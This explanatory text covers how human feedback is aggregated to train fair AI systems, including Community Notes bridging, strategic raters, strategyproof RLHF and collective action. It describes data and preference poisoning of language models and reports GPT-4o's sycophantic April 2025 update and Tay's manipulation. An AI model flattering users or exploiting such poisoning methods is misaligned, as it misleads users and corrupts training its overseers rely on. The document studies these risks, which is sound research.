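If the errors pull dissenters' predicted votes towards the majority, a jury could include dissenters without representing their views. The study doesn't establish that this happens. Careless raters also disagree with other people and are hard to predict, so they may account for part of the extra error. The researchers also left out demographic information, which jury learning uses, and didn't test jury learning itself.

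### Rewarding agreement across camps

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, uses a rule that rewards agreement between people who usually disagree. Contributors write notes on misleading posts, and other contributors rate each note "helpful" (1), "somewhat helpful" (0.5) or "not helpful" (0). The bridging algorithm then fits this formula to all the ratings:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

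Here μ is the overall tendency to rate notes as helpful, and iᵤ is how generous the rater is. The algorithm uses only the ratings to place the viewpoints of the rater and the note on a line, at positions fᵤ and fₙ. The product of these positions is positive if they are on the same side of the midpoint and negative if they are on opposite sides. The remaining term, iₙ, is the note's helpfulness after allowing for viewpoint. In the original version, described in *Birdwatch* (2022), a note counted as helpful if iₙ was at least 0.40 and as not helpful if it was −0.08 or less. Notes in between needed more ratings.

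Suppose 80 raters are in one camp and 20 in the other, and the algorithm places the camps at +1 and −1. All 80 rate the first note helpful, and all 20 rate it not helpful. For a second note, 64 of the 80 and 16 of the 20 rate it helpful, and the rest rate it not helpful. Both notes have 80% support, so a simple vote can't separate them. Under the formula, the first note's ratings are 1 in the larger camp and 0 in the smaller one. The average of the two camps is 0.5, and the note's viewpoint term accounts for the difference between them. The second note averages 0.8 in both camps. If μ and iᵤ add up to 0.3, iₙ is 0.2 for the first note and 0.5 for the second, and only the second passes.

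In this simple case, the algorithm in effect gives two groups equal weight, but it finds the groups itself. In the forum example, it would favour B if raters called their first choice helpful, their second somewhat helpful and their last not helpful. If the larger camp were closer to the midpoint, however, that camp's ratings would count for more. The real system also penalises large values, more heavily for iₙ than for viewpoints, so it attributes ratings to viewpoint where it can.

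X switched from a majority rule to this algorithm at the end of February 2022. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compares the eight months before the switch with the seven months after. Contributors became less clearly divided into two opposing camps, and this also held among those active in both periods. But the share of negative interactions between contributors rose from 32% to 39%, and the new algorithm gave fewer notes a verdict.

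It is less clear whether the notes improved. Independent evaluators scored 80 sampled notes from each period, and the later notes had a higher average score (28.8 against 15.5), but the difference was not statistically significant. Because the study had no control group and the pool of contributors was growing at the time, it also can't establish that the algorithm caused the changes.

The algorithm looks for agreement across only one divide. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted it to 212.9 million ratings and added a second axis. The first axis matched the political divide between left and right, and they interpret the second as trust in institutions. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided people politically, X had published 71.5% of those closest to the middle of the second axis and 11.7% of those furthest from it. A note can therefore have support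 from left and right but remain unpublished because people who trust institutions and people who don't disagree about it.

Adding a second axis would not necessarily change this, because the notes' helpfulness scores were equally low in both versions of the formula. Some of the notes may have been less helpful. Andreou and Sirivianos treat whether X should publish the notes as a design choice. A developer who used this method for fairness feedback would also have to choose which disagreements a judgement must bridge.

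Agreement across camps also doesn't show that a judgement is fair to people outside those camps. If left-wing and right-wing raters share a prejudice against foreigners, both sides will support a decision that reflects it, and that decision will score well. An objection from the few foreign raters would look like noise, or like a viewpoint that the decision failed to win over.

Training a language model on bridging scores could add further problems. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model predicts how different types of contributor would rate a draft note, the formula turns these predictions into an expected iₙ, and the language model learns to write notes that raise it. The researchers warn that a model trained only for this score would settle on bland, "optimally inoffensive"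 notes. It might also learn to write notes that persuade both camps without being accurate. The researchers suggest rewarding new styles and approaches as well as high scores.

A bland answer could avoid saying whether a policy discriminates. Both camps might accept it even if the designers want the AI to identify discrimination clearly.

X already trains a model on this kind of feedback. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) describes a note writer, based on X's Grok model, that learned from what contributors had previously found helpful. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), which studied a different system, 13.1% of a language model's notes reached "helpful" status, compared with 18.0% of human notes, and only 1.1% reached "not helpful", compared with 4.1%. Bland writing might explain why the AI notes received fewer verdicts of both kinds.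 But they were also posted later and received fewer ratings, and the algorithm marks down notes with few ratings, so the lower share of "helpful" verdicts may have nothing to do with how the notes were written.

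## Raters who misreport to get the model they want

The rules for combining judgements all treat raters' answers as sincere. But a rater who understands the rule being used may get a model she prefers by giving answers she doesn't believe.

Suppose 100 raters again compare the forum policies A (delete), B (warn) and C (leave up). This time 55 rank them A, B, C and 45 rank them B, A, C. Each rater compares every pair once, and the developers adopt the policy with the most pairwise wins (the Borda count). Then 11 of the 45 pretend they would rather leave the comments up than delete them.

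| Policy | Wins if everyone is honest | Wins if 11 raters misreport |
|---|---|---|
| A | 155 | 144 |
| B | 145 | 145 |
| C | 0 | 11 |

B now wins, even though nobody changed an answer about A and B. The 11 raters lied only about A and C, and everyone actually agreed on how those two compare. If all 100 raters put their favourite's main rival last, A would win again with 110 points. C would come second with 100, ahead of B with 90, even though every rater thinks C is the worst policy.

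This lie fails under pairwise majority rule, because A still beats B by 55 to 45 and C by 89 to 11, but other lies can work. In the earlier cycle, 40% of raters rank the policies A > B > C, 35% rank them B > C > A, and 25% rank them C > A > B. Kemeny's rule puts A first. If the 35% pretend that C is their favourite, C beats both rivals by 60 to 40, so they get their second choice instead of their last.

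### One rater against ten

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) ask how much damage such raters could do to a language model. They describe each response with numbers, called features, for qualities such as politeness or length. Each rater has a weight for each feature, positive if she wants more of it and negative if she wants less. Her reward for a response is the sum of its features, each multiplied by her weight for it, and social welfare is the average reward across raters.

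Raters in this setting care only about how the final language model behaves. A strategic rater can answer comparisons as if she had different weights. A training method is strategyproof if no rater can get a model she likes better by misreporting her weights, whatever the other raters report.

The researchers showed that one existing method, which estimates each rater's weights and then maximises everyone's combined reward, can fail badly because of a single rater. In a simplified version of their example, ten raters care only about whether a response avoids stereotypes, and an eleventh cares only about whether it mentions a certain charity. Each rater puts a weight of 1 on the feature they care about, and nobody cares about bullet points.

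| | Avoids stereotypes | Mentions the charity | Bullet points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response P | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Response Q | 0 | 0.1 | 10 |

If all the raters answer honestly, P has a total reward of 90 and Q has 0.1, so the method picks P. If the eleventh rater instead answers as if she cared only about bullet points, with a weight of 10, Q's total appears to be 100 and the method picks Q. She gains 0.1 and each of the others loses 9.

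A rater can exaggerate a preference without stating a weight, because the method infers weights from choices. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if two responses differ by one point on a feature, a rater with a weight of 1 sometimes picks the one with less of it, but a rater with a weight of 10 almost never does. A rater can therefore make her weight look larger than it is by always picking the response with more of the feature she prefers.

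The example works only because the method lets one rater express a preference as strong as those of the other ten combined. Developers could block this lie by scaling every rater's weights to the same total, but that would also erase real differences in how much people care, and raters could still lie in other ways. Kleine Buening and colleagues showed that MaxMin-RLHF is vulnerable too, because a rater can exaggerate her dislike of an option to appear to be the worst-off person, whom the rule protects.

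### Why truthfulness can cost so much

No training method can avoid this problem in every situation without sometimes producing a much worse model. The reason goes back to a theorem that Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s. It covers voting rules that don't use chance, let voters rank the options in any order, and allow at least three options to win. The only such rule that never rewards misreporting is a dictatorship, which always picks the same voter's favourite.

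Kleine Buening and colleagues used the theorem to prove that with k raters, any strategyproof method will in some cases achieve no more than about 1/k of the best possible welfare. The argument runs as follows:

1. Take a strategyproof training method and give it several possible responses, each with a feature of its own. A rater's weights can then express any ranking of the responses.
2. Suppose each rater values her first choice at 1, her second at 0.99 and the rest at almost 0. The method now works as a voting rule, and it is still strategyproof.
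3. By the theorem, it must either be a dictatorship or have at most two responses that can ever win.
4. If only two can win, all the raters might agree on a first and second choice that are both different from these two. Welfare is then close to 0.
5. If the method is a dictatorship, suppose there are ten raters. The dictator's favourite is the other nine's last choice, and her second choice is their favourite. Her favourite gives a total welfare of about 1, while her second choice would have given 9.99.

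Choosing a dictator at random doesn't solve the problem. If the ten raters all have different favourites but the same second choice, any dictator's favourite gives a total of about 1, while the second choice would give 9.9.

This result concerns the worst case. If raters mostly agree, even a dictatorship can produce a model that nearly everyone likes. But the theorem means that developers who want a strategyproof method with better guarantees have to restrict the kinds of choice they use it for.

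### Taking the median

One such restriction is to limit the choices to points on a single line. Suppose a lender asks five raters how many of 100 applicants from group B it should accept, and their honest answers are 18, 20, 22, 24 and 36. Each rater wants the result to be as close as possible to her honest answer.

| The fifth rater's answer | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 36 (honest) | 24 | 22 |
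| 96 | 36 | 22 |
| 10 | 18.8 | 20 |

If the lender uses the mean, the fifth rater can get exactly what she wants by answering 96. If it uses the median, the middle answer, exaggerating has no effect and answering 10 moves the result further from her goal. The other four answers keep the median between 20 and 22, and an honest answer already makes it 22, the closest she can get to her goal.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, show that every strategyproof method can be described as offering each rater a menu of possible results. The other raters' reports determine her menu, and an honest report gets her the result she likes best on it.

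Kleine Buening and colleagues extended the median to many features with a method they call Pessimistic Median of MLEs (an MLE is a maximum likelihood estimate). Developers would:

1. estimate each rater's weights separately, by finding the weights that best explain her choices;
2. work out a range of weights around each estimate that probably contains the true ones;
3. take the median across raters for each feature, for every combination of weights within those ranges;
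4. score each possible model by its lowest reward under any of these medians, and pick the model with the highest score.

The last step is cautious because it guards against estimates that are too favourable. Leaving out logarithms and fixed constants, the researchers proved two guarantees, which hold with high probability:

- A rater's gain from misreporting is at most about κ√(d/n).
- The welfare lost compared with the best possible model is at most about √(d/k) + ck√(d/n).

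Here d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per rater, and k is the number of raters. The factors κ and c are larger when the comparisons reveal less about the ways a model might behave.

If each rater makes four times as many comparisons, the limit on the gain from lying halves. But doubling the number of raters doubles the second part of the welfare bound unless each rater also makes four times as many comparisons, or eight times as many in total. The guarantees also weaken as features are added. A neural reward model may represent a response with thousands of features, while a rater may judge fewer than a hundred pairs. In that case, the limit on the gain from lying is too loose to be useful.

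### What the median needs

The 1/k result doesn't apply to this method because the researchers assume that developers can adjust each feature without affecting what is possible for the others. Each feature then becomes a separate choice between more and less, and taking the median gives the majority's choice. Someone who wants more of a feature can't gain by asking for less of it, and exaggerating makes no difference once the developers know whether she wants more or less.

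This assumption often fails for standards of fairness. For example, when base rates differ between groups, an imperfect loan model can't have both equal precision and equal error rates. Suppose three raters value the two standards as follows, and the developers adopt the one with the higher median value.

| Rater | Equal precision | Equal error rates |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 3 |
| Second | 2 | 6 |
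| Third | 6 | 5 |
| Median | 4 | 5 |

Equal error rates win initially. The first rater prefers equal precision, so she claims to value it at 6. This raises its median to 6, and equal precision wins instead. The total value to the three raters falls from 14 to 12. Using the median protected each column from extreme answers, but it didn't prevent a rater from misreporting to change which column won.

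The welfare guarantee also depends on the median being close to the average when there are many raters. The two are close if views are spread evenly around the average, but not if a minority feels strongly. If 60 raters give a feature a weight of −1 and 40 give it +4, the median is −1 and the average is +1. The median method would reduce the feature even though raters as a whole would benefit from more of it, and recruiting more raters in the same proportions wouldn't change that. The students who needed to hear about the Pell Grant could lose out in the same way.

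Developers who can't prove that a method is strategyproof can still test it by simulating raters and searching for lies that would benefit them. An and Du describe this approach in auction design, where researchers call the largest gain from misreporting "regret". They warn that a weak search can miss the most effective lie, so a rule that seems safe in training may fail against someone who searches harder.

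### Voting on one question at a time

Wojtowicz and colleagues also assume that rewards are weighted sums of features, but study a model that only makes choices between two options. Under their simplest strategyproof rule, raters vote separately on each choice. The rule counts which option each rater prefers and ignores how strongly, so raters gain nothing by exaggerating. Another rule picks a rater at random for each choice and follows her preference.

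They proved that ordinary RLHF is also strategyproof if raters always pick the option they prefer and the model later faces the same mix of choices as the raters did. This seems to contradict the opening example. Under these conditions, each rater does as well on average as if the model followed a randomly chosen rater's answer each time.

Both results are correct, because they assume different uses of the trained model. In the opening example, the developers adopt only the top policy, so their lie about A and C does the 11 raters no harm. Wojtowicz and colleagues' model would sometimes choose between A and C, and the lie would make it pick C more often. That would hurt the 11 raters more than they gained on the choice between A and B. Strategic misreporting is therefore a bigger danger when developers train a model to give only the highest-scoring response.

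The result also depends on raters always picking what they prefer. If honest raters sometimes waver, someone with a mild preference can still gain influence by never wavering.

Following a random rater ignores how strongly people hold their preferences, and Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that there is no limit to how far the resulting welfare can fall short of the best possible. The shortfall is largest when a few people care a great deal about something that most others mildly oppose. In four real datasets, on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model responses, they found only limited welfare losses. Those losses are based on preferences that the researchers had estimated from people's ordinary choices, so they show how much welfare the rule loses, not how much people would misreport under other rules.

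### Charging for influence

Another way to discourage exaggeration is to make it expensive. In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) considered groups, such as hospitals in one city, that share the cost of training a language model. Each group reports how much it values different responses, and the provider trains the model to maximise the total reported value, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

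Without charges, a group can nearly always gain by making its preferences look more extreme. If it places some value on every response but likes some more than others, it can understate how much it values its least favourite. The trained model then produces that response less often. Sun and colleagues confirmed in tests on language models that misreporting in this way could benefit a group.

Their remedy adapts the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payment from auction theory, which charges each group for the loss its participation causes to the others. Suppose one hospital would gain 10 from version A of a chatbot, while two others would gain 7 and 5 from version B. With honest reports, B wins by 12 to 10. The first hospital could get A by claiming a gain of 13, but it would then pay the 12 that the others lost, leaving it 2 worse off than if it had told the truth.

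Sun and colleagues proved that with their version of this payment, no group can do better than by reporting truthfully, and that this remains approximately true if the reports contain errors. But to set a group's charge, the provider has to know how well the other groups would have done without it, which could in principle mean training another model for each group.

Charges suit fairness feedback badly, though they make sense for organisations that are buying a service. A refused loan applicant may care most about the outcome and have the least money to spend on influencing it. Developers could pay every rater the same fee in advance and deduct the charges from it, which would keep the incentive to be honest. But the same charge would still discourage a poor rater more than a rich one, because a dollar matters more to her.

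### Weighting raters by their record

Developers could instead give more weight to raters whose past answers were accurate, so that lying would reduce a rater's later influence. Hao and Duan proposed an online-learning scheme for strategic raters in 2024, one of several incentive schemes listed in *Users as Annotators* (2025). That paper proposes filtering and weighting feedback from ordinary users based on known differences in quality between models, since a careful user should usually prefer the better model's response.

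This could work for a question with a known answer, such as which of two summaries contains a factual error. But it is hard to say what makes a judgement of fairness accurate.

Developers could look for misreporting by checking whether each rater agrees with the others. In the opening example, 89 raters say that A is better than C and 11 say the opposite. If the developers halve the weight of those 11, A wins again, by 144 to 134. That is the right result if the 11 were lying. But they would have given the same answers if they sincerely thought that deleting comments was worse than leaving them up, and the developers would then have halved their influence for holding a minority view. Raters who know about the test also have a reason to guess what the majority will say instead of giving their own opinion.

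Developers can't use repayment records to determine whether an applicant deserved a loan despite the risk. They could instead compare raters' answers with their own target, but then any rater who objects to the target loses influence for objecting.

Consistency doesn't show that a rater is honest either, because a strategic rater can tell the same lie every time. Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing inconsistent raters can also change the majority verdict.

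### Do raters behave like this?

To gain from misreporting, a rater has to care about the final model, have some idea of how the developers combine answers, and guess roughly what other raters will say. She also needs enough influence to change the result. In the opening example, one liar would only have reduced A's wins from 155 to 154. A crowdworker who judges 20 pairs for a model she will never use has little reason to misreport, but loan applicants or people who use the same chatbot every day have more.

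The best experimental evidence comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, had people respond to 24 proposals for splitting $10, some supposedly from an AI and some from other people. They told people in one group that their answers would train an AI they would meet in a later session.

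Among 213 participants, those who thought they were training an AI rejected offers of $3 or less more often than the control group did. A second experiment with 335 people found the same effect, and it was about as strong in people told that only others would meet the AI. In that experiment, the training groups also rejected $4 offers more often, though researchers usually count these as fair. A model trained on their responses would therefore learn a stricter standard than people apply when they don't think they are training anything.

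*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reported five such experiments. When the researchers invited participants back and told them their answers would no longer train an AI, those who had trained one before still rejected more unfair offers.

These people changed their answers to influence a model, but it isn't clear that they were misreporting. Someone who accepts $2 may think the offer is unfair but want the money. If she rejects it to teach an AI, her answer may be closer to her real view of fairness. Participants also gave up little money. They received only 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost them at most 15 cents.

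People also did not seem to be working out how to benefit themselves. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), some participants trained an AI that would respond to proposals in a later session. Accepting low offers would have earned them money immediately and taught the AI to accept low offers, which they could have exploited later. They rejected unfair offers anyway, and the researchers concluded that they were relying more on intuition than calculation.

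Many people may not pay enough attention to be strategic. In *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026), most participants agreed to let their choices train an AI but didn't read the explanation of how it would use them. Those who skipped the explanation behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers. People who choose to read it may already care more about fairness, so reading it may not have caused the whole difference.

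These experiments support the assumption that some raters care about the final model. They don't show that raters will work out the most effective lie, because participants weren't competing with people of opposite views under a known aggregation rule. Researchers could test this by asking people for private judgements that affect nothing, then asking the same questions after explaining the rule and how other raters lean. Strategic raters should change their answers more when the rule is a mean than when it is a median.

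## Coordinated groups and open feedback channels

A single dishonest rater can rarely change a model much unless the developers' rule gives her unusual influence. A coordinated group can do more, partly because many models change a decision only when the data cross a threshold. In the earlier decision tree, where 20 of 60 similar borrowers had repaid, one extra "accept" label didn't change the decision. But if 20 raters each added one, the estimate would rise to 40 out of 80. That would meet the tree's 50% threshold, and the tree would accept all the borrowers in that group.

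Researchers call this kind of coordination algorithmic collective action. It doesn't have to involve lying. For example, borrowers might agree to start reporting rent payments that a lender had overlooked.

### How much influence a group's share buys

Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, set out the model that most later work uses. A firm trains on data from its users. A fraction α of them, the collective, agree on a strategy, which is a rule for changing the data they supply. If P₀ is the distribution of ordinary data and P* the distribution of the changed data, the firm trains on the mixture

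P = αP* + (1 − α)P₀

The collective's success, S(α), is how often the trained model behaves as the members want. The critical mass is the smallest α that achieves a chosen level of success.

One possible aim is to plant a signal, so that the model gives a chosen answer whenever an input carries some distinctive mark. Freelancers might want a job platform to recognise a certain skill in any résumé with a particular formatting. If the members can change both their résumés and the labels, and the firm's model fits its data as well as possible, then

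S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) × Δ × ξ

Here ξ is the share of ordinary data that already carries the mark. Δ is the largest lead that any other answer has over the chosen one in such data, and it can't exceed 1. If Δ is 1 and one ordinary résumé in 1,000 carries the mark, a collective of 1% succeeds at least 90% of the time. If one in 100 carries it, the collective needs about 9% for the same guarantee. A rarer mark needs fewer people because the members compete only with ordinary data that carry the same mark.

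Hardt and colleagues tested how a coordinated group could influence a model, using nearly 30,000 freelancers' résumés. By changing fewer than 125 of the 25,000 training résumés (under 0.5%), they could reliably control the model's predictions for marked résumés. When they changed only the text and not the labels, they needed to change about 10% of the résumés in the target category. Even then, they could get the category onto the model's list of predicted skills, but not reliably to the top. The experiment doesn't show that 125 people could change how the model treats unmarked résumés.

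Fairness more often calls for erasing a signal, which means getting the model to ignore something it now uses, such as sex. Members keep their other data the same but supply the label that would be most likely if nobody knew their sex. Success is the share of people whose prediction would be the same without that information, and the guarantee is

S(α) ≥ 1 − (2(1 − α)/α) × τ

where τ measures how much the information changes the probability of a label, on average. If τ is 0.05, a collective of 10% has a guarantee of only 10%, while one of 30% has a guarantee of 77%. Both formulas leave out a term for imperfect models, which Hardt and colleagues corrected in 2024.

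Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, explain why erasing a signal is harder than planting one. A group planting a signal can pick a mark that hardly anyone else has, but a group erasing a signal has to outweigh all the ordinary data that still support the old association. It may therefore take fewer people to add a new bias to a model than to remove an existing one.

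### A minority that relabels its own data

In *Fairness for the People, by the People*, Ben-Dov, Samadi and colleagues (2025) apply the erasure strategy to fairness. They assume a firm that trains for accuracy and has little reason to protect a minority. Only minority members take part, because the majority may prefer things as they are. Participants can change only their labels. In lending, people who have never borrowed but always pay their bills could report those bills as repaid loans. On social media, a minority could flag slurs in its own language that the platform's guidelines overlook.

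Ideally, each member would supply the label she would most likely have had as a member of the majority. Ben-Dov and colleagues proved that for an optimal classifier, complete success with this strategy is equivalent to a form of counterfactual fairness that covers only the minority. But nobody knows the true counterfactual labels, so the researchers proposed three ways to estimate who would have had a favourable one:

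- train a model on the majority's data alone and see what it predicts for each member;
- find the majority members most similar to her and count how many have favourable labels;
- measure how similar she is to the nearest majority members with favourable labels.

The group then ranks its members who have unfavourable labels, and the highest-ranked members change their labels. Changing more labels usually makes the model fairer, up to a point, but less accurate.

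A poster by Ben-Dov and colleagues illustrates the idea with a toy example in which the average odds difference falls from 0.13 to 0.03 while the error rate stays at 0.15. This requires changing only six labels, according to the project's web page, *Minority Collective Action for User-Side Fairness*. The main experiments used six existing datasets.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Groups compared |
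|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Whether a defendant reoffends | Race |
| Adult | Whether someone earns over $50,000 | Race |
| ACS-Income | Whether someone earns over $50,000 | Race |
| HSLS | A high-school student's exam result | Race |
| Waterbirds | Whether a picture shows a landbird or a waterbird | Land or water in the background |
| CivilComments | Whether an online comment is toxic | Mention of Christians or Muslims |

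The researchers picked part of the minority at random, relabelled some of that group's data, trained a model and repeated this ten times. The lowest average odds difference that the group could achieve fell as more of the minority took part, then levelled off at about 30% participation. Changing labels at random worked worst, but none of the three methods was best on every dataset. With data on only ten majority members, the group could achieve nearly the same trade-off between fairness and error as with data on all of them, although it might have to change more labels.

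Past a certain number of changes, the gap grew again, because the model had started to favour the minority over the majority. A group that can't see the firm's model would have trouble knowing when to stop.

### What relabelling cannot do

A minority acting alone can't always make a model fair. Ben-Dov and colleagues constructed a case in which the majority is so large that it alone determines the model's decision boundary. The model classifies the majority perfectly and the minority no better than chance, whatever labels the minority supplies. The true and false positive rates each differ by 50 percentage points between the groups, so the average odds difference is 0.5. In the experiments, methods that the firm itself can apply eliminated the gap but made the model much less accurate. At low levels of error, relabelling did about as well as those methods.

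Wrong guesses about the counterfactual labels weaken the strategy too. If a quarter of the guesses are wrong, the shortfall in the guarantee doubles, so the guarantee for the 30% collective in the earlier example falls from 77% to 53%. The strategy also assumes the same facts matter for both groups. If managers from the majority mostly have degrees and those from the minority mostly have experience, asking what label a similar majority member would have isn't much help.

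A more basic problem is that people often don't control their labels. Defendants can't edit the record of whether they reoffended, a lender keeps its own list of defaults, and the minority in Waterbirds consists of images, not people. The experiments show what would happen if part of a minority changed its labels, but not that a real group could do so. For the tactic to work, the firm must also train on the changed data. To get around this, *Test-Time Collective Action* (2026) proposes that users alter what they submit when the model makes a decision about them.

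People may have little reason to join, either. In the model by Hardt and colleagues, joining has a cost c, and outsiders get a fraction γ of the benefit. Joining is worthwhile only if S(α) is greater than c/(1 − γ). A fairer loan model helps everyone in the minority, including those who did nothing, so γ is close to 1 and self-interest alone would rarely be enough. Ben-Dov and colleagues cite research in which people did act on behalf of their group after their community or the media encouraged them to.

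Even with these limits, the results show that steering a model against a firm's aims can make it fairer. The change departs from the firm's target if that target is the lowest possible error, but not if it includes equal error rates. Some relabelling could still do harm. Reporting a default as a repayment could lead a lender to offer loans that people can't afford, whereas reporting rent as a repaid loan gives the lender real evidence that someone pays her debts. A group that wanted to widen the gap could use much the same technique, and Ben-Dov and colleagues warn about malicious groups.

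### Groups with different aims

A lender could face several such groups at once. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, Karan, Karahalios and colleagues (2025) repeated the résumé experiment with two groups, each using its own mark to get its own answer. In one test, either group succeeded nearly 100% of the time when acting alone, but success could fall to nearly 25% when both acted.

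The groups' aims in that test didn't conflict. They had chosen different marks and different answers, but the software that prepares text for the model treated both marks as the same. In another test, where the software processed the marks differently, a second group sometimes helped. Groups that can't inspect a firm's system would struggle to predict which of these will happen.

Karan and colleagues also simulated groups of 10 to 50 people who changed their film ratings to influence a recommender system. Two groups promoting different films helped each other, as did two groups demoting different films. A group promoting films and a group demoting others hindered each other, even though the researchers had picked groups with very different tastes. The size of a group mattered more than how alike its members were.

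Battiloro and colleagues worked out how the strength of groups depends on whether their aims agree. Suppose four groups each supply 10% of the data. If they want the same answer for the same cases, they have the strength of one group supplying 40%. If their cases don't overlap, each has only the strength of its own 10%. If they want different answers for the same cases, none has any guarantee of success. In a simulation where four groups together supplied 40% of the data, the average guarantee was 0.97 when groups of similar size agreed and close to zero when they all disagreed. Even without a guarantee, one group may still win, perhaps by a narrow margin, because the model has to give some answer.

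The researchers then trained real classifiers on synthetic and US Census data that two groups had altered. Across 60 set-ups, gradient-boosted trees always met the guarantee, and logistic regression fell short in two. But in 17 of the 60, the guarantee was so weak that any result would have met it.

Neither paper studied groups with rival standards of fairness, but the same interactions could arise. One group might relabel data to help young applicants while another tries to reward long-standing customers, who tend to be older. Neither group would need to know about the other. In the decision tree, if 20 raters add "accept" and another 20 add "refuse", the estimate is 40 out of 100 and the tree still refuses everyone. A developer who looked only at the decisions could not tell that 40 people had tried to change them.

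### How small a share of corrupted data can matter

Small amounts of deliberately corrupted data can also change how a language model behaves. Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, studied how this could affect speakers of African American Vernacular English. They trained small Llama models on ordinary instructions mixed with a few harmful examples that linked the dialect to racial stereotypes. When these made up 1% of the data, or about 40 examples, responses to prompts in the dialect became markedly more toxic, while responses to the same prompts in Standard American English changed comparatively little. The effect was stronger in the 3-billion-parameter model than in the 1-billion-parameter model.

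A developer who tested such a model only in standard English could miss the problem. But the corrupted examples were responses for the model to imitate, whereas raters in RLHF usually choose between responses. So the result doesn't show that 1% of raters could do the same damage.

Evidence on comparisons is less clear-cut. Abbas and colleagues report that in PoisonBench, a 2024 benchmark by Fu and colleagues, the effect of corrupted comparisons grew with the logarithm of their share. On that pattern, raising the share from 0.1% to 1% would add about as much effect as raising it from 1% to 10%, so the first few corrupted comparisons matter most. They also describe work by Wang and colleagues in which reversing a small number of choices made a model's responses longer without much effect on its other behaviour.

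Theory suggests that larger changes need far more data. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) analyses reversed choices in a simplified form of direct preference optimisation. Each reversal can shift the training by only a limited amount, so the number needed grows at least in proportion to how strongly the honest data pull the model away from the attacker's goal. Reversals can't reach some goals at all. The paper also cites a result by Nika and colleagues that attackers who add new comparisons need a number proportional to the size of the original dataset. Under those conditions, an attacker facing ten times as much honest data would need about ten times as many corrupted comparisons.

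These findings are compatible if small shares mostly produce narrow effects, such as a change on one subject or in one dialect, and changing a model's general behaviour takes much larger ones. That would match the résumé experiment, where fewer than 125 people could control only the marked cases. None of the studies of comparisons tested how many it would take to change a model's standard of fairness, so developers have no threshold they can treat as safe.

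Sincere raters could have a concentrated effect too. If 1% of raters always object to a certain kind of joke, and few other comparisons involve such jokes, those raters may largely determine how the reward model scores those jokes.

### Tay

Developers whose systems learn from the public have less control over who takes part than those who recruit raters. Tay, a chatbot for 18- to 24-year-olds that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016, was an early example of the risk. The BBC's *Tay*, a news report on the company's apology, describes how the chatbot soon began denying the Holocaust. Microsoft took it offline within 24 hours and blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people".

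It isn't clear how much Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from its users, though people often cite it as a model that users taught to be racist. PCWorld reported that Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, didn't explain how the attack worked. Many people believed that users had told Tay to "repeat after me" and that it then added the phrases to its vocabulary. If Tay mostly repeated what it had just read, the attack exploited a feature of the chatbot, and we can learn little from it about training on feedback.

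The Tay episode shows how quickly a hostile group can exploit an open channel in a way its designers overlooked. Lee said that Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but not for this one. The episode was not a dispute about fairness, since the users weren't offering competing views of how a chatbot should treat people, and Microsoft plainly hadn't wanted the resulting tweets.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

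Feedback from ordinary users can cause problems even when no hostile group is involved. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that Sunday night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

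OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, covering qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the response. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update that made a model more sycophantic had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs ratings probably made the shift worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The company called this an early assessment and gave no figures for each change's contribution.

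A new signal can change which answer scores highest. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If users' ratings count for 20% of the total, the candid answer wins by 0.74 to 0.58. If they count for 50%, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.65. This can happen without any user lying or changing their mind, and the developers may have thought they were just listening to users more.

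OpenAI's pre-release checks didn't stop the sycophantic update. None of the tests the company required before a launch measured sycophancy. A small number of users had tried the update and seemed to like it, but that trial relied partly on thumbs ratings, the same kind of feedback that had helped cause the problem, so the result was weak evidence that the model was behaving as intended. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, which it later called the wrong decision.

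Users in this case weren't objecting to unequal treatment either, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that they coordinated or misreported. But the model clearly departed from its designers' target, because OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. Sincere feedback through an open channel can therefore move a model away from a written target if many users share a leaning that the target rules out.

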